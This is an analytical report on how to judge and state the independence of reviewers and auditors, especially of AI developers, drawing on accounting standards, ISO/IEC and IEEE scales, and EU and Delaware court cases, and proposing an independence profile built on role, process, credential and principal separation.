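# How Independent Is an Oversight Body? Separating Roles, Processes, Credentials and Principals

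## What an independent reviewer is for

An independent reviewer checks another party's work without being under that party's control. Outside auditors examine company accounts, public agencies investigate air crashes, and a few organisations now test AI models that other companies built. In this report, a reviewer is any person, team, firm, public body or AI system that checks someone else's work. The developer is the party whose system, accounts or conduct the reviewer checks. In AI, it is the company that builds the model.

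People want a separate reviewer when the developer knows more than those who rely on its claims and also gains from a favourable verdict. Neither condition would matter much alone. A buyer can sit on a chair before paying, so the carpenter's interest in the sale does little harm, and anyone can take advice from an expert who has nothing to sell. Developers of the most capable AI models meet both conditions. Testing a model takes data, logs and access to the model itself. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers hold most of this material and so largely decide what gets assessed, who runs the tests, who pays and what the public learns. It also draws on a 1983 economic analysis by Steven Shavell, in which those who carry on a risky activity know most about its risks but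 may spend too little on understanding them. A reviewer may therefore have to discover things the developer had no reason to look for, as well as check its claims.

Self-assessment still has considerable advantages. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), the US telecommunications agency NTIA acknowledged that companies have better access to their own material than outsiders do, and that internal evaluations were more mature than external ones at the time. A software trade group had told NTIA that companies would examine themselves less thoroughly if they had to publish the results. NTIA nonetheless thought self-assessment was unlikely to be enough, because companies often keep the findings to themselves and may excuse faults that an outsider would not. It relied on public comments and experience in other fields and did not quantify this leniency, but it is hard to see why AI developers would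 be an exception.

### Who checks, who pays and who relies on the result

Suppose a developer announces that "an independent team" approved its new model for release. Accountants have standard names for the parties to such a review. In ISAE 3000, the international standard for reviews of anything other than past financial results (Malaysian Institute of Accountants, *Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information*, 2022), the developer is the responsible party and the team is the practitioner. Whoever hired the team is the engaging party, and the people who rely on its report when they decide to use the model are the intended users. One company can hold two of these roles, as when a developer hires its own reviewer.

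Under the standard's definition of assurance, the practitioner gathers evidence to raise the confidence of intended users "other than the responsible party". Work that only advises the developer's managers, however good, is consulting, which the standard excludes.

Whoever hires a reviewer has a say in what it reviews. According to ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, the responsible party, the users or both may hire the practitioner, who then agrees the scope, reporting and access with whoever did so. If the developer in the example hired the team, the team agreed with the developer what it would examine. If a group of hospitals had hired the team before adopting the model, the team would have agreed this with the hospitals instead, though they would still have needed the developer to open its files.

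ICAEW also warns that a report published on a website may reach people who do not fully understand its purpose. Such readers could easily misunderstand the word "approved", because it can describe different kinds of review. Under ISAE 3000, a reviewer can give reasonable assurance, which requires reducing the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. It can also give limited assurance, which means stating whether it found anything that suggested a material error. The reviewer might have run its own tests, or it might have checked the developer's account of the developer's own tests. All of these are legitimate, but a hospital would want to know which it was getting.

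### First-, second- and third-party assessment

Standards bodies classify assessments by the assessor's relationship to what is being assessed. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing, inspection and certification, defines three types. A first-party assessment comes from the provider of the object, or from the object itself if it is a person or an organisation. A developer that tests its own model is therefore making a first-party assessment. A second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest in the object, such as a bank that tests the model before buying it. A third-party assessment comes from a body that is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object. A laboratory can make one if it neither answers to the developer nor intends to use the model.

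An outside body that acts for the provider and under its control still performs a first-party assessment. The standard's example is a consultant who conducts a company's internal audits. The test is control, not who signed a contract with whom, so neither being a separate organization nor taking a fee from the developer is enough by itself to classify the "independent team", though how far a fee amounts to control is disputed. ISO/IEC count consumer-protection regulators as second parties because these regulators represent users. A third party is therefore not always the most independent assessor, since a regulator with a public budget may be much freer of the developer than a certification firm that depends on developers' fees.

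SIST's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the Slovenian edition of the same vocabulary, uses "declaration" when a provider vouches for its own product and "certification" when a third party does. It has no special term for a second party's statement. A developer would be misusing the term if it described its model as certified on the word of consultants under its own direction. Even a proper certification gives no contractual or legal guarantee in itself.

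### Independence in fact and in appearance

ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from the control or authority of another person or organisation. To call a reviewer independent, we therefore have to name that other party, the referent, just as we have to say who someone is taller than.

Accountants also distinguish independence of mind from independence in appearance. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) defines both in its code of ethics. Reviewers have independence of mind, or independence in fact, when they reach a conclusion free of influences that compromise professional judgement. They have independence in appearance when they avoid facts and circumstances so significant that "a reasonable and informed third party" would probably conclude that their integrity, objectivity or professional scepticism had suffered.

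In practice, judgments of independence depend mostly on appearance, because nobody can inspect a reviewer's state of mind, whereas shareholdings, contracts and reporting lines leave records. The imagined third party in the IESBA code need not be an accountant, but weighs every relevant fact that the accountant knows or could reasonably be expected to know. An arrangement that appears independent only because its terms are confidential would therefore fail the test.

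Either kind of independence can exist without the other. A scrupulous tester who owns shares in the developer may reach the same verdict she would have reached without them, which would make her independent in fact but not in appearance. A professor with no money at stake may go easy on the developer because he has admired its founder for twenty years, even though he would pass most of the checks that outsiders know how to make.

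IESBA describes five kinds of threat, and the team in the announcement could face any of them. The team may be hoping for another contract (self-interest) or evaluating a safeguard it helped design (self-review). It may have argued the developer's case in public (advocacy) or worked beside the same engineers for years (familiarity). It may also fear losing access if its report is harsh (intimidation). When a threat is too great, the code requires accountants to remove its cause, apply a safeguard that reduces it to an acceptable level, or give up the work.

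### What independence leaves out

A reviewer who is wholly independent of the developer can still be useless, because a sound review also requires competence, access, impartiality and authority, and independence doesn't guarantee any of these. Each of the hypothetical reviewers below has only one of the five properties.

| Property | What it means | A reviewer with this property alone |
|---|---|---|
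| Independence | The developer does not control the reviewer | A columnist with no ties to the developer and no technical training, who has read only the press release, made up her mind beforehand and can stop nothing |
| Competence | The reviewer can find faults and interpret evidence | An expert tester on the developer's staff, with a bonus that depends on the launch, no log-in for the model and no say in its release |
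| Access | The reviewer can see the systems, records and people that the question calls for | A new administrator at the developer, paid partly in shares, who can open every log, understands none of them and has no vote |
| Impartiality | The reviewer does not lean towards either outcome | A temporary clerk at the developer who does not mind how the review turns out, and has no training, log-in or vote |
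| Authority | The reviewer can act on a finding, for instance by blocking a release | A director with a large shareholding who can veto the launch, but sees only a one-page summary that she cannot assess |

Independence and impartiality are the easiest to confuse, and ISO/IEC gave them separate definitions only in the 2020 edition. Impartiality is objectivity about the outcome. The columnist lacks impartiality, although nobody controls her. Kalkar and colleagues add that a neutral evaluator may hold views about AI, so long as those views do not determine the finding in advance. They want institutions to expect bias and manage it, and they doubt that organisational separation or professional credentials protect against it well enough.

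Reviewers with more access to a model are often less independent. The people who see most of a model work for the company that built it, and an outsider sees only what that company agrees to show. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports of developers restricting evaluators' view of model details and demanding very quick results. They borrow the phrase "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them" to describe a review limited to material the developer selected. They propose making "insufficient evidence" a valid finding, so that a developer cannot get a pass by withholding material. This seems right, though it works only if the people who rely on the review treat such a finding as bad news.

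Competence is scarce for a different reason. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified evaluators that overlaps heavily with developers' own staff, so a strict rule against past ties to developers would shrink it further. Evaluation methods are also new. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, which puts even a skilled reviewer with no conflicts of interest at a disadvantage.

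Many reviewers have very little authority, though it is the property that readers of an announcement are most likely to assume they have. Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner who cannot obtain the promised level of assurance must disclaim any conclusion, or withdraw where the law allows, if a qualified conclusion would not be enough. This is a real power because the developer loses the signature it wanted, but the developer can still release the product unless a law, contract or internal rule makes release depend on that signature.

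### Four separations behind one announcement

The developer in the example could call its team independent on four different grounds. Role separation holds if different people built and approved the model, even if both groups answer to the same manager. Process separation holds if the team chose its own questions, evidence, methods and timetable. Credential separation holds if the release needed a key, account or signature that the developer could neither use nor issue. Principal separation holds if someone other than the developer appointed, paid and instructed the team, and the developer cannot dismiss it.

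These arrangements can occur in almost any combination. Engineers from another team at the developer, working to their manager's checklist, have role separation but perhaps no other kind. An outside firm hired by the developer may fully control its methods but still depend on the developer for its next job. A public agency may have no obligations to the developer but still have to work from whatever documents the developer sends. The announcement would read the same in each case. A single grade would also obscure these differences, but an independence profile would show them by stating how far each separation holds against a named referent.

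The question is pressing in December 2026 because six signatories of the White House's AI accord (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The White House, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, calls a committee of each company's own board "independent" but calls the auditor only "external". If a company controlled its external auditor, the audit would still be a first-party assessment in the ISO/IEC vocabulary.

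## Stating whom the reviewer is independent of, and in what

Independence is a relation, so a reviewer can be independent of one party and beholden to another. American company law treats it this way. In *Beam ex rel. Martha Stewart Living Omnimedia, Inc. v. Stewart* (2004), the Delaware Supreme Court said that a judge assessing a director must ask "independent from whom and independent for what purpose?" Monica Beam, a shareholder, wanted to sue Martha Stewart on behalf of Stewart's own company, over Stewart's sale of shares in another firm. The board normally decides whether to bring such a suit, and Beam could bypass it only by giving reason to doubt that a majority of its six directors could consider the suit independently of Stewart. Stewart and the company's president could not, so Beam needed to raise doubt about one more director, and she pointed chiefly to friendships. The court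 found that the friendships she described did not raise a reasonable doubt. It assessed only whether these directors were independent of Stewart, not whether they were independent in general. Elberg, Laukitis and Mayer-Cesiano (2022), lawyers at a firm that advises boards, therefore warn directors that independence for one purpose may not carry over to another.

Gerald MacCallum's *Negative and Positive Freedom* (1967) analysed freedom in much the same way. He argued that freedom always involves a person, an obstacle the person is free from, and something the person is free to do or become. Speakers often leave one of these out, which does no harm if the context supplies it. But if Smith is "free to leave the country" because no law stops him, he may still lack the fare. Similarly, an evaluator may be "free to publish" because her contract doesn't forbid it, yet have no hope of another contract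 if she does.

### The full form of a claim

For reviewers it helps to add two more terms, because their freedom usually rests on a rule or contract and lasts only as long as that does. A full claim then reads:

> Reviewer R is independent of party Y, as regards decision or evidence Z, by arrangement W, over period T.

For instance, a testing laboratory (R) might be independent of a developer (Y) in choosing and scoring its tests (Z), because the contract gives it sole control of both (W), until the contract expires in June (T). If the developer leaves any of this out, readers will tend to assume the laboratory is more independent than it is.

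"The review was independent" does not specify the reviewer, R. A firm with no stake in the developer may send a tester who has just applied for a job with that developer, in which case the firm's independence is weak evidence of the tester's.

Leaving out whom the reviewer is independent of can do more damage. In 1977 the New York Stock Exchange required listed companies to have an audit committee made up only of directors "independent of management", as Gregory recounts in *Variations in Director Independence Standards* (2024). A director who did business with the company could still qualify, unless the board decided that the relationship would interfere with his judgement. Shortening the phrase to "independent directors" would have wrongly implied that they had to be independent of the company too.

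If a claim of independence doesn't state what it covers, independence in one matter can be mistaken for independence in all. A laboratory that chooses its own tests may have had no say in which version of the model it received. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding limited to a stated version, purpose and set of conditions, with a list of what the evaluators excluded. They also want findings reviewed again whenever the developer deploys an update. A claim of independence needs similar limits, since a developer could avoid interfering with the tests and still decide which parts of the system go untested.

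With W, readers can check a contract, charter or statute instead of trusting a promise not to interfere. They can also see which of the four separations the developer is relying on. T matters because a tester on a one-year contract has at most a year of independence, and probably less if she hopes for renewal.

### Independent of the companies, or of the state as well?

A long dispute between the European Commission and Germany centred on the choice of Y. A 1995 EU directive required every member state to set up authorities to supervise the handling of personal data, and to let them act "with complete independence", but it did not define that phrase. In Germany, the authorities that supervised private companies belonged to the Länder, the federal states, and the law of every Land put them under state scrutiny.

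Germany argued that the directive required functional independence, meaning that a supervisor had to be free of the companies it supervised and of external pressure. In Germany's view, scrutiny by the Land was not external, because the supervisor and those who scrutinised it belonged to the same administration and had to pursue the same aims. This argument had some logic, because other German authorities supervised data handling by public bodies and answered only to their parliaments, so each kind of supervisor was free of the bodies it supervised. The Commission argued that a supervisor had to be free of all influence, including that of other public authorities.

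In *Commission v Germany* (2010), the Court of Justice of the European Union sided with the Commission. The Court said that a public body is ordinarily independent when it can act without instructions or pressure, and that the directive had added the word "complete". It also drew on a parallel regulation that barred the EU's own data protection supervisor from seeking or taking instructions from anybody. Finally, it considered the authorities' purpose, which was to strike a fair balance between privacy and the free movement of data. They could do so only if they were objective towards everyone with an interest in the result.

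The argument from the word "complete" is weak by itself, since a supervisor could be completely independent of companies without being independent of anyone else. The argument from purpose is much better, because a Land government often had an interest. The government might be the company's partner in a joint project, want the company's databases for tax collection or policing, or favour a firm that mattered to the regional economy.

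The Court held that the mere risk of political influence was enough to compromise the authorities' independence. It cited no decision that a government had distorted, and it accepted that Germany meant only to keep the authorities within the law. But a supervisor who knows that a government can cancel her decisions may start making decisions it would like, which the Court called "prior compliance". The authorities also had to remain above any suspicion of partiality, a requirement close to what accountants call independence in appearance.

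Germany's most serious objection was that officials who can intervene against citizens and companies should take instructions from a government that answers to parliament. Otherwise, it argued, nobody whom voters can remove is responsible for what those officials do. The Court replied that judges could still review the authorities' decisions, that parliament could define their powers and require reports from them, and that either parliament or the government could appoint their heads. "Complete independence" therefore required the authorities to be free of companies and governments when they made decisions, but left them subject to the law and to the legislature that set them up.

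Not everyone was satisfied with this. SCL's *The Independence Illusion*, an article from a society for technology lawyers, pointed out that if a judge sleeps through closing arguments, we expect someone to step in, and that person will probably act for the state. The example shows a gap, because a court can annul an unlawful decision more easily than it can make an inactive supervisor act.

In June 2026 the US Supreme Court reached a result much closer to Germany's position. It held, by six votes to three, that Congress may not restrict the president's power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission and similar agencies, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that only officials whom the president can remove stay accountable to the president and, through him, to the people,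 according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*. A trade commissioner may still be wholly independent of the companies she investigates, but calling her agency independent without saying of whom may now lead readers to believe wrongly that it is independent of the White House.

### Staff, offices and terms of service

By law, the six members of Austria's Data Protection Commission were independent and took no instructions, which seemed to give the commission what the German authorities had lacked. In *European Commission v Republic of Austria* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union called such independence essential but insufficient, because the commission still had close ties to the government. Its managing member, who ran the daily business, was a federal official whose superior supervised him and assessed him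 for promotion. Its office was staffed by Federal Chancellery employees, although the commission was also supposed to supervise the Chancellery. The Chancellor could demand information on every aspect of the commission's work at any time.

Austria answered that the office only carried out the commission's decisions and that its staff took instructions from the commission. The Court rejected this because the members had other jobs and relied heavily on the staff, who could therefore affect decisions without formally making any. The Chancellor's right to information gave him no vote, but the Court thought it could expose the commission to indirect influence because it was unconditional. The Court did not require a separate budget. A ministry could provide the money and staff, as long as this did not compromise the commission's independence.

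In the full form, Austria had relied on a narrow R (the six members) and a narrow W (the ban on instructions). An outside safety board has much the same weakness if it reads only papers written by the developer's employees.

A ban on instructions also does little to protect a supervisor whom the authorities can remove early. In 2008 Hungary appointed András Jóri as its data protection supervisor for six years. Parliament then replaced his office with a new authority from January 2012, and Jóri had to leave more than two and a half years early. In *Commission v Hungary* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union found that Hungary had broken EU law. Hungarian law had allowed early removal on grounds such as long incapacity or a criminal conviction, but Hungary had relied on none of them. The Court was again concerned about prior compliance. A supervisor who thinks her term may be cut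 short has a reason to please the authorities from her first day. A statement of T should therefore include who can shorten the period and on what grounds.

### Parties that are easy to confuse

The European cases concerned independence from the supervised bodies and the government. An AI review can involve at least seven parties, and a true statement that the reviewer is independent of one of them may mislead readers about the rest.

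| Party (Y) | Why a reviewer might not be free of it |
|---|---|
| The developer | It wants a good result and usually decides who gets access to the model |
| Its investors | They may lose money if a release slips, and may own part of the reviewer too |
| Its competitors | They gain from a bad result and may be the reviewer's other clients |
| The funder of the review | It can stop paying, or pay only for the questions that interest it |
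| The supplier of computing power | It can withdraw the machines that the tests run on |
| The government | It may want to use the model, protect a national industry or avoid embarrassment |
| A shared professional circle | It contains the reviewer's friends, former colleagues and possible employers |

Delaware law separates a developer from its investors, though people often treat them as one party. Under section 144 of the state's corporation law, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, the board of a listed company can determine that a director is independent of the corporation and, where a transaction calls for it, of the controlling stockholder. For the stockholder, the board applies the stock exchange's usual criteria as if the stockholder were the corporation. The same substitution would work for AI reviewers. One could list the ties to the developer that would disqualify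 a reviewer, then check whether she has any of them to its largest investor. In a case about a committee that negotiated with the holding company IAC, the Delaware Supreme Court (2024) held that every member had to be independent of the controlling stockholder for the committee to stand in for arm's-length bargaining. Shareholders had plausibly alleged that one member was not independent.

A reviewer's ties to the developer's competitors attract less suspicion, perhaps because a harsh verdict looks independent. A consultant who earns most of her income from a rival may be independent of the developer and still have a reason to find fault. Ties to suppliers of computing power are also easy to miss, though *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluation as free from undue influence by both developers and whoever provides the infrastructure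 for the tests.

A professional circle is the hardest party to name because it has no address or contracts to identify it by. When shareholders sued several directors and officers of the software company Oracle, the board gave the matter to a special committee of two Stanford professors who were also Stanford graduates. CCBJ's *Director Independence Standards* describes how the defendants' ties to Stanford became central to the court's analysis. The committee wanted the case dismissed, but the court refused because the committee had not shown that it was independent. According to the legal publisher FindLaw, the court explained that economic, personal and other relationships can all compromise independence.

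The challenge to the independence of Stewart's friends on her board failed, while the one to the Stanford professors succeeded, partly because the burden of proof differed. Beam had to overcome a presumption in favour of the directors, whereas the Oracle committee had to establish its own independence. For a public claim about an AI review, the Oracle rule seems fairer, because the developer knows the reviewer's ties and the public doesn't.

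### Four vague claims, rewritten

The claims below, and the few facts given with them, are invented. In the first example, a developer that has published its safety board's charter announces, "Our independent safety board approved the release."

> The board's three outside members are independent of the product managers in voting on this release, because the charter gives the managers no vote. We do not know how long the members serve, who can remove them, or who selects the evidence they read.

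The rewritten claim does not cover the chief executive. If she appoints the board's members and can dismiss them at will, the board has little independence from her, even if it is fully independent of the managers.

A second developer writes that "an independent firm evaluated our model". The developer paid the firm, but their contract forbids the developer to alter the scores.

> Until they deliver their report, the firm's testers are independent of the developer in scoring the tests they ran on the March version, because the contract bars the developer from changing the scores. We do not know who chose the tests, whether the developer can cut the report, or whether the firm expects further work from the developer or its rivals.

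The fee does not make the claim about the scores false, but it is a reason not to extend that claim to the firm's overall verdict, where the firm has more room to be lenient.

With a government institute, people tend to assume that public money settles the matter. "The national AI institute independently tested the model" might come down to this:

> The institute's staff are independent of the developer in their pay, which the state covers for the current budget year. It is unknown whether a minister can direct the tests or withhold the findings, or whether the developer can end the institute's access to the model.

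Even the word "tested" may need explaining. Adan and colleagues report that in a 2025 exercise that several countries' institutes ran jointly, Kenya's institute built new tasks and translated test data into Kiswahili, but they found no record that it ran any of the models. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. An institute can therefore contribute a good deal to a test without controlling how it is run, so Z should say whether it controlled the testing or only contributed to it.

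Finally, a company reports that "an independent AI reviewer checked the code", which another AI model had written.

> For this one run, the reviewing model judges this change independently of the model that wrote the code, because it runs separately and receives only the code. We do not know which company trained each model, who wrote the reviewer's instructions, or who can overrule or replace it.

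Here Y is the other model, though many readers will take it to be the company. If the company trained and instructs both models, the claim gives no assurance about the company. Running the models separately also does not prevent them from making the same mistakes.

### When the short form is enough

Where a law or professional code defines "independent", the word is useful shorthand because it can stand for pages of criteria. A lawyer or accountant might therefore object that stating whom the reviewer is independent of, and in what, is needlessly cumbersome. The objection is right in such cases, and MacCallum would agree, since he let speakers omit whatever the context supplies.

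For example, in June 2026 a Delaware judge applied section 144's new presumption of independence for the first time (Simmerman, Sorrels and Cramer, *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets New Section 144*, 2026). If a listed company's board finds a director independent under the rules of the New York Stock Exchange or Nasdaq, a shareholder can overcome the presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts". The shareholder in this case pointed to board seats and investments that directors shared with the company's founder, but the judge held that these were not significant enough. Everyone in the courtroom could look up what "independent" meant and argue about whether the directors met the definition, though the test may be too lenient.

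The shorthand fails when someone reuses the word without its definition. Suppose a listed AI developer staffs its safety committee with directors who count as independent under stock exchange rules, and then advertises "independent safety oversight". Those rules cover a director's ties to the company, not who designs the safety tests or whether the committee sees the raw results. Most readers of the advertisement will not know that "independent" comes from those rules.

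Even a legal definition of independence may not apply in a new setting. Austria, supported by Germany, argued before the Court of Justice that its Data Protection Commission already qualified as an independent court or tribunal under EU law, and must therefore be independent enough to supervise data protection. The Court rejected this argument because "complete independence" in the data protection directive had its own meaning, which depended on the directive's wording and aims. A developer can easily avoid this problem by citing the definition it is using, as in "independent of the company under Nasdaq's listing rules, as of March 2026". Readers can then see that the claim has nothing to do with the tests.

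## Grading independence and choosing how much is needed

A developer can name the other party, the matter, the arrangement and the period, and still describe a weak review. Readers also need to judge how much independence the developer is claiming and whether it is enough for the decision at hand. Software engineers, car makers and inspectors have published scales for judging this, but the scales measure different things. The four separations, which are working definitions rather than an established standard, make it possible to compare them.

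### A test for each separation

In the tests below, the referent is the product team that built an AI model.

Role separation holds if no reviewer helped make the thing under review. Two engineers who share a manager meet this standard if one writes the code and the other checks it. An outside consultant doesn't meet it when evaluating a safeguard they helped design, so being an outsider doesn't guarantee even role separation.

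Process separation holds if the reviewer can run a check that the product team would rather she didn't run, use methods and evidence that the team did not select, and finish before the decision is made. A tester who has her own log-in to the model, writes her own tests and decides when she is done meets this standard, even if the head of the product team is also her boss. A professor who may ask anything but sees only a file that the team compiled does not meet it, because the team selected his evidence.

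A reviewer has credential separation if a release would fail when the product team tried to go ahead without her key, account or signature. This would happen if the release system accepted a model only with a code from a device she carries, and nobody on the team could register another device. The code proves only that she approved the release, and she may have done so without reading anything. An adviser whose agreement isn't required lacks credential separation, even if she reads carefully.

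A reviewer has principal separation from the product team only if the team cannot appoint, pay, instruct or dismiss the reviewer. If a hospital hires a laboratory to test the model before buying it, and the developer has no part in the contract, the laboratory has principal separation from both the team and the whole company. Internal auditors who report to the company's board may have principal separation from the team, but not from the company.

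An independence profile rates each separation as full, partial, none or unknown. A "partial" rating should always be followed by what is missing, as in "partial: the developer cannot dismiss the firm, but it pays the firm's fee".

### Four published scales

IEEE (2005), the engineers' professional association, set out the most detailed of these scales in an annex to IEEE 1012, its standard for checking that software meets its specification and serves its purpose. The annex defines three kinds of independence. Reviewers have technical independence if they took no part in developing the software, form their own understanding of the problem and use their own test tools, or at least check any tools they share with the developer. They have managerial independence if they belong to a separate organisation, choose what to test, how and when, and can report their findings without the developer's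 approval. They have financial independence if an organisation other than the developer controls their budget.

IEEE also describes five common forms of review. Classical reviewers are fully independent in all three ways. Modified reviewers answer to the lead contractor, which does some of the development itself, so their managerial independence is weaker. Integrated reviewers work with the developers and give up some technical independence in return for quick feedback. Internal reviewers are the developer's staff and have each kind of independence only conditionally. Embedded reviewers, also staff, have very little independence of any kind, because they attend the same meetings as the developers and mainly check that everyone followed the procedures. In AI, "embedded evaluator" has come to mean an outsider who works inside the developer with almost as much access as an employee.

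IEEE (2025) has since published a new edition of the standard, and the three kinds of independence remain in use elsewhere. *SWE-141*, in NASA's software handbook, requires all three for the agency's most important projects. NASA normally gives this work to its own verification facility, so the reviewers are independent of the project but not of NASA.

Car makers have a shorter scale in ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles. 42how's *EPB System Functional Safety Note (19)*, an article for automotive engineers, explains its four grades. At I0 a check is only advisable, but whoever does it should not be the author. At I1 someone other than the author must do it. At I2 the checker must come from another team and have a different direct superior. At I3 the checker must come from another department or organisation, separate in management, resources and the authority to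 release the work. The required grade rises with the component's safety level. IEC 61508, the more general standard that ISO 26262 is based on, has a similar progression from an independent person to an independent department to an independent organisation.

ISO/IEC 17020 covers inspection bodies, which examine things like lifts, boilers and vehicles. Until March 2026, the standard sorted them into types A, B and C. The new edition has only type A and type non-A, which European Accreditation's *Publication of the new international standards* says reduces ambiguity. Inspection bodies have three years to move to the new edition, according to UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*, so buyers may come across the old types until 2029.

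The *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026) from NATA, the Australian accreditation body, sets out the current requirements for each type of inspection body. A type A body must be independent of the parties involved, including purchasers and regulators. It may not design, make, sell, own, use or maintain the items it inspects or competing items. It also may not share an owner, a board appointee or a senior manager with a company that does, unless the link cannot influence an inspection. All other bodies are type non-A and must keep inspection separate from their other work. In a non-A body, the same person may not make and inspect the same item unless the rules for that kind of inspection explicitly allow it and the results do not suffer.

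| Scale | Role | Process | Credential | Principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 1012 | Technical independence: reviewers took no part in development | Technical and managerial independence: own tools, choice of tests, methods and schedule | Not graded | Managerial and financial independence: separate organisation and budget |
| IEC 61508 | Independent person | Not graded | Not graded | Independent department or organisation, in part |
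| ISO 26262 | I0 and I1: a different person | Not graded | I3, in part: separate authority to release | I2: different superior. I3: separate management and resources |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Type A: no involvement with the item. Non-A: normally a different person | Not graded: both types follow the same rules on methods | Not graded | Type A: no shared owner, superior or contract that gives influence |

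Only IEEE's scale grades process separation, so a reviewer can get the top grade on the other three scales while depending on the developer for evidence. ISO/IEC's final draft of the inspection standard even lets an inspection body borrow equipment from the manufacturer if the body takes responsibility for the equipment's suitability and calibration. The type A rules do not mention fees, so a manufacturer can pay a type A inspector as long as the contract gives the manufacturer no influence over the result.

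None of the scales fully covers credential separation. ISO 26262 comes closest with I3, but an organisation can formally separate release authority and still leave the developer's staff with a working password.

### One grade or a profile

One reviewer can be more independent than another in one respect and less so in another, so the four separations don't form a single scale from a colleague's second look up to an outside body with its own funding. For example, a developer's chief executive might hire an outside firm to review a model, but the firm reads only a file that the product team compiled. An internal test team might run its own tests on the same model, even though its budget and jobs depend on the head of the product team.

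| Separation from the product team | Outside firm | Internal test team |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Full | Full |
| Process | None: it sees only the team's file | Full |
| Credential | None | None |
| Principal | Full: the chief executive hires, pays and instructs it | None: the head of the product team controls its budget and jobs |

If the product team left a failed test out of the file, the firm would probably miss it. The internal testers might find the fault but play it down. Which review is worth more depends on whether missing evidence or pressure on the reviewer is the bigger worry. The assessment also changes with the referent. Measured against the whole company, the firm's principal separation drops to "none", because the chief executive works for the company.

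This kind of conflict is common. If each separation is simply present or absent, there are 16 possible profiles and 120 ways to pair them. In 65 pairs, one reviewer has every separation the other has and at least one more, so they are easy to rank. In the other 55, each reviewer has a separation that the other lacks. IEEE's forms include such a pair, since modified reviewers are weaker in managerial independence and integrated reviewers in technical independence. Anyone who ranks them has to decide which weakness matters more, and readers can't see that decision in a single grade.

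Still, there is a good case for a single grade. A legislator can write "type A" into a law, and a court can tell whether a company complied. A hospital choosing among fifty laboratories will not want to read fifty profiles. Profiles are also easy to abuse, because a developer can advertise the three favorable lines and leave out the fourth.

A grade causes the most trouble when it adds the separations together, because a very generous budget can then make up for having no evidence. It does much less harm when it names a minimum profile. IEEE's "classical" label does this, since it requires all three kinds of independence. "Non-A" does not, because it only means that a body failed to meet the type A requirements, so an inspector with her own department and budget gets the same label as one who sits beside the designer. A law could define a few named grades by the least they require of each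 separation, and make reviewers publish the full profile as well. Lawmakers would then have a short label to use, and readers could still check each separation.

Under ISO/IEC 17020, an inspection body can be type A for one activity and non-A for another, so the grade applies to the activity rather than the whole organisation. An AI evaluator that sells advice to one developer and has no dealings with another should likewise have a separate profile for each.

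### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a scale made for AI in *Frontier AI Auditing*. It covers audits of "frontier" developers, whose systems are at most a year behind the most capable ones. Its four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, describe how much confidence is justified in an audit's conclusions.

At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, they have more access to non-public information than at AAL-1, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at risks across the company. Their reliance on the company's word continues to fall at higher levels, and at AAL-4 they can rule out deception by the company on anything that matters to the findings. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which they call the peak of current practice, as a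 baseline for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

The levels mostly track the evidence part of process separation and how much of the company the audit covers. They depend little on who appoints or pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues treat independence as a separate requirement for auditors, with its own conflict-of-interest rules. A firm chosen by the developer could therefore carry out an AAL-2 audit and see more than a firm chosen by a regulator to carry out an AAL-1 audit, but it would also have more reason to please the developer. A developer that announces an AAL should publish the auditor's independence profile beside it.

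### Severity, motive and reversibility

More separation is not always better, because each kind has drawbacks. How much a review needs should depend first on the harm that could follow if the reviewer missed a fault. IEEE's 2005 text gives software a level from 1 to 4, based on the severity of an error's consequences and the likelihood of conditions that would contribute to it. Software gets at least a 3 if an error could kill someone, even when those conditions are infrequent, and at most a 2 if the consequences would be negligible. IEEE generally requires classical review at level 4, while modified review is appropriate at level 3.

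NASA's criteria are cruder, and probably harder to dispute. NASA requires independent review for human spaceflight, projects that cost more than $1 billion over their lifetime, and projects that carry significant radioactive material. It also requires review for some cheaper projects with important payloads, and for any others that a senior official selects. A project that qualifies but gets no review money from NASA's central programme must pay for the review itself or obtain a waiver. Paying for its own review seems to conflict with financial independence, unless someone outside the project controls the money once the project has handed it over.

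It is best to set the level of independence early, and the developer should not set it alone. A National Academies Press report on Space Shuttle software advised managers to widen a review, whatever the cost, when an undiscovered error would be expensive, and above all when large changes coincided with a critical deadline. It also warned that deadlines and tight budgets can push managers to narrow the review instead.

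Severity shows how much protection a review needs, but the kind of protection depends on what the developer would gain by misleading the reviewer. If an honest mistake is the main worry, separating roles and processes provides most of the protection, because a reviewer with a fresh view and her own tests may notice what the author overlooked, unless she tends to make the same mistakes. If the developer stands to gain a great deal from passing the review, the reviewer also needs evidence that the developer did not select and a principal who will not punish her for reporting what she finds. IEEE's levels do not account for motive, so a hospital that wrote software for its own wards would get the same review as a start-up that would go bankrupt without a sale, if an error would do equal harm.

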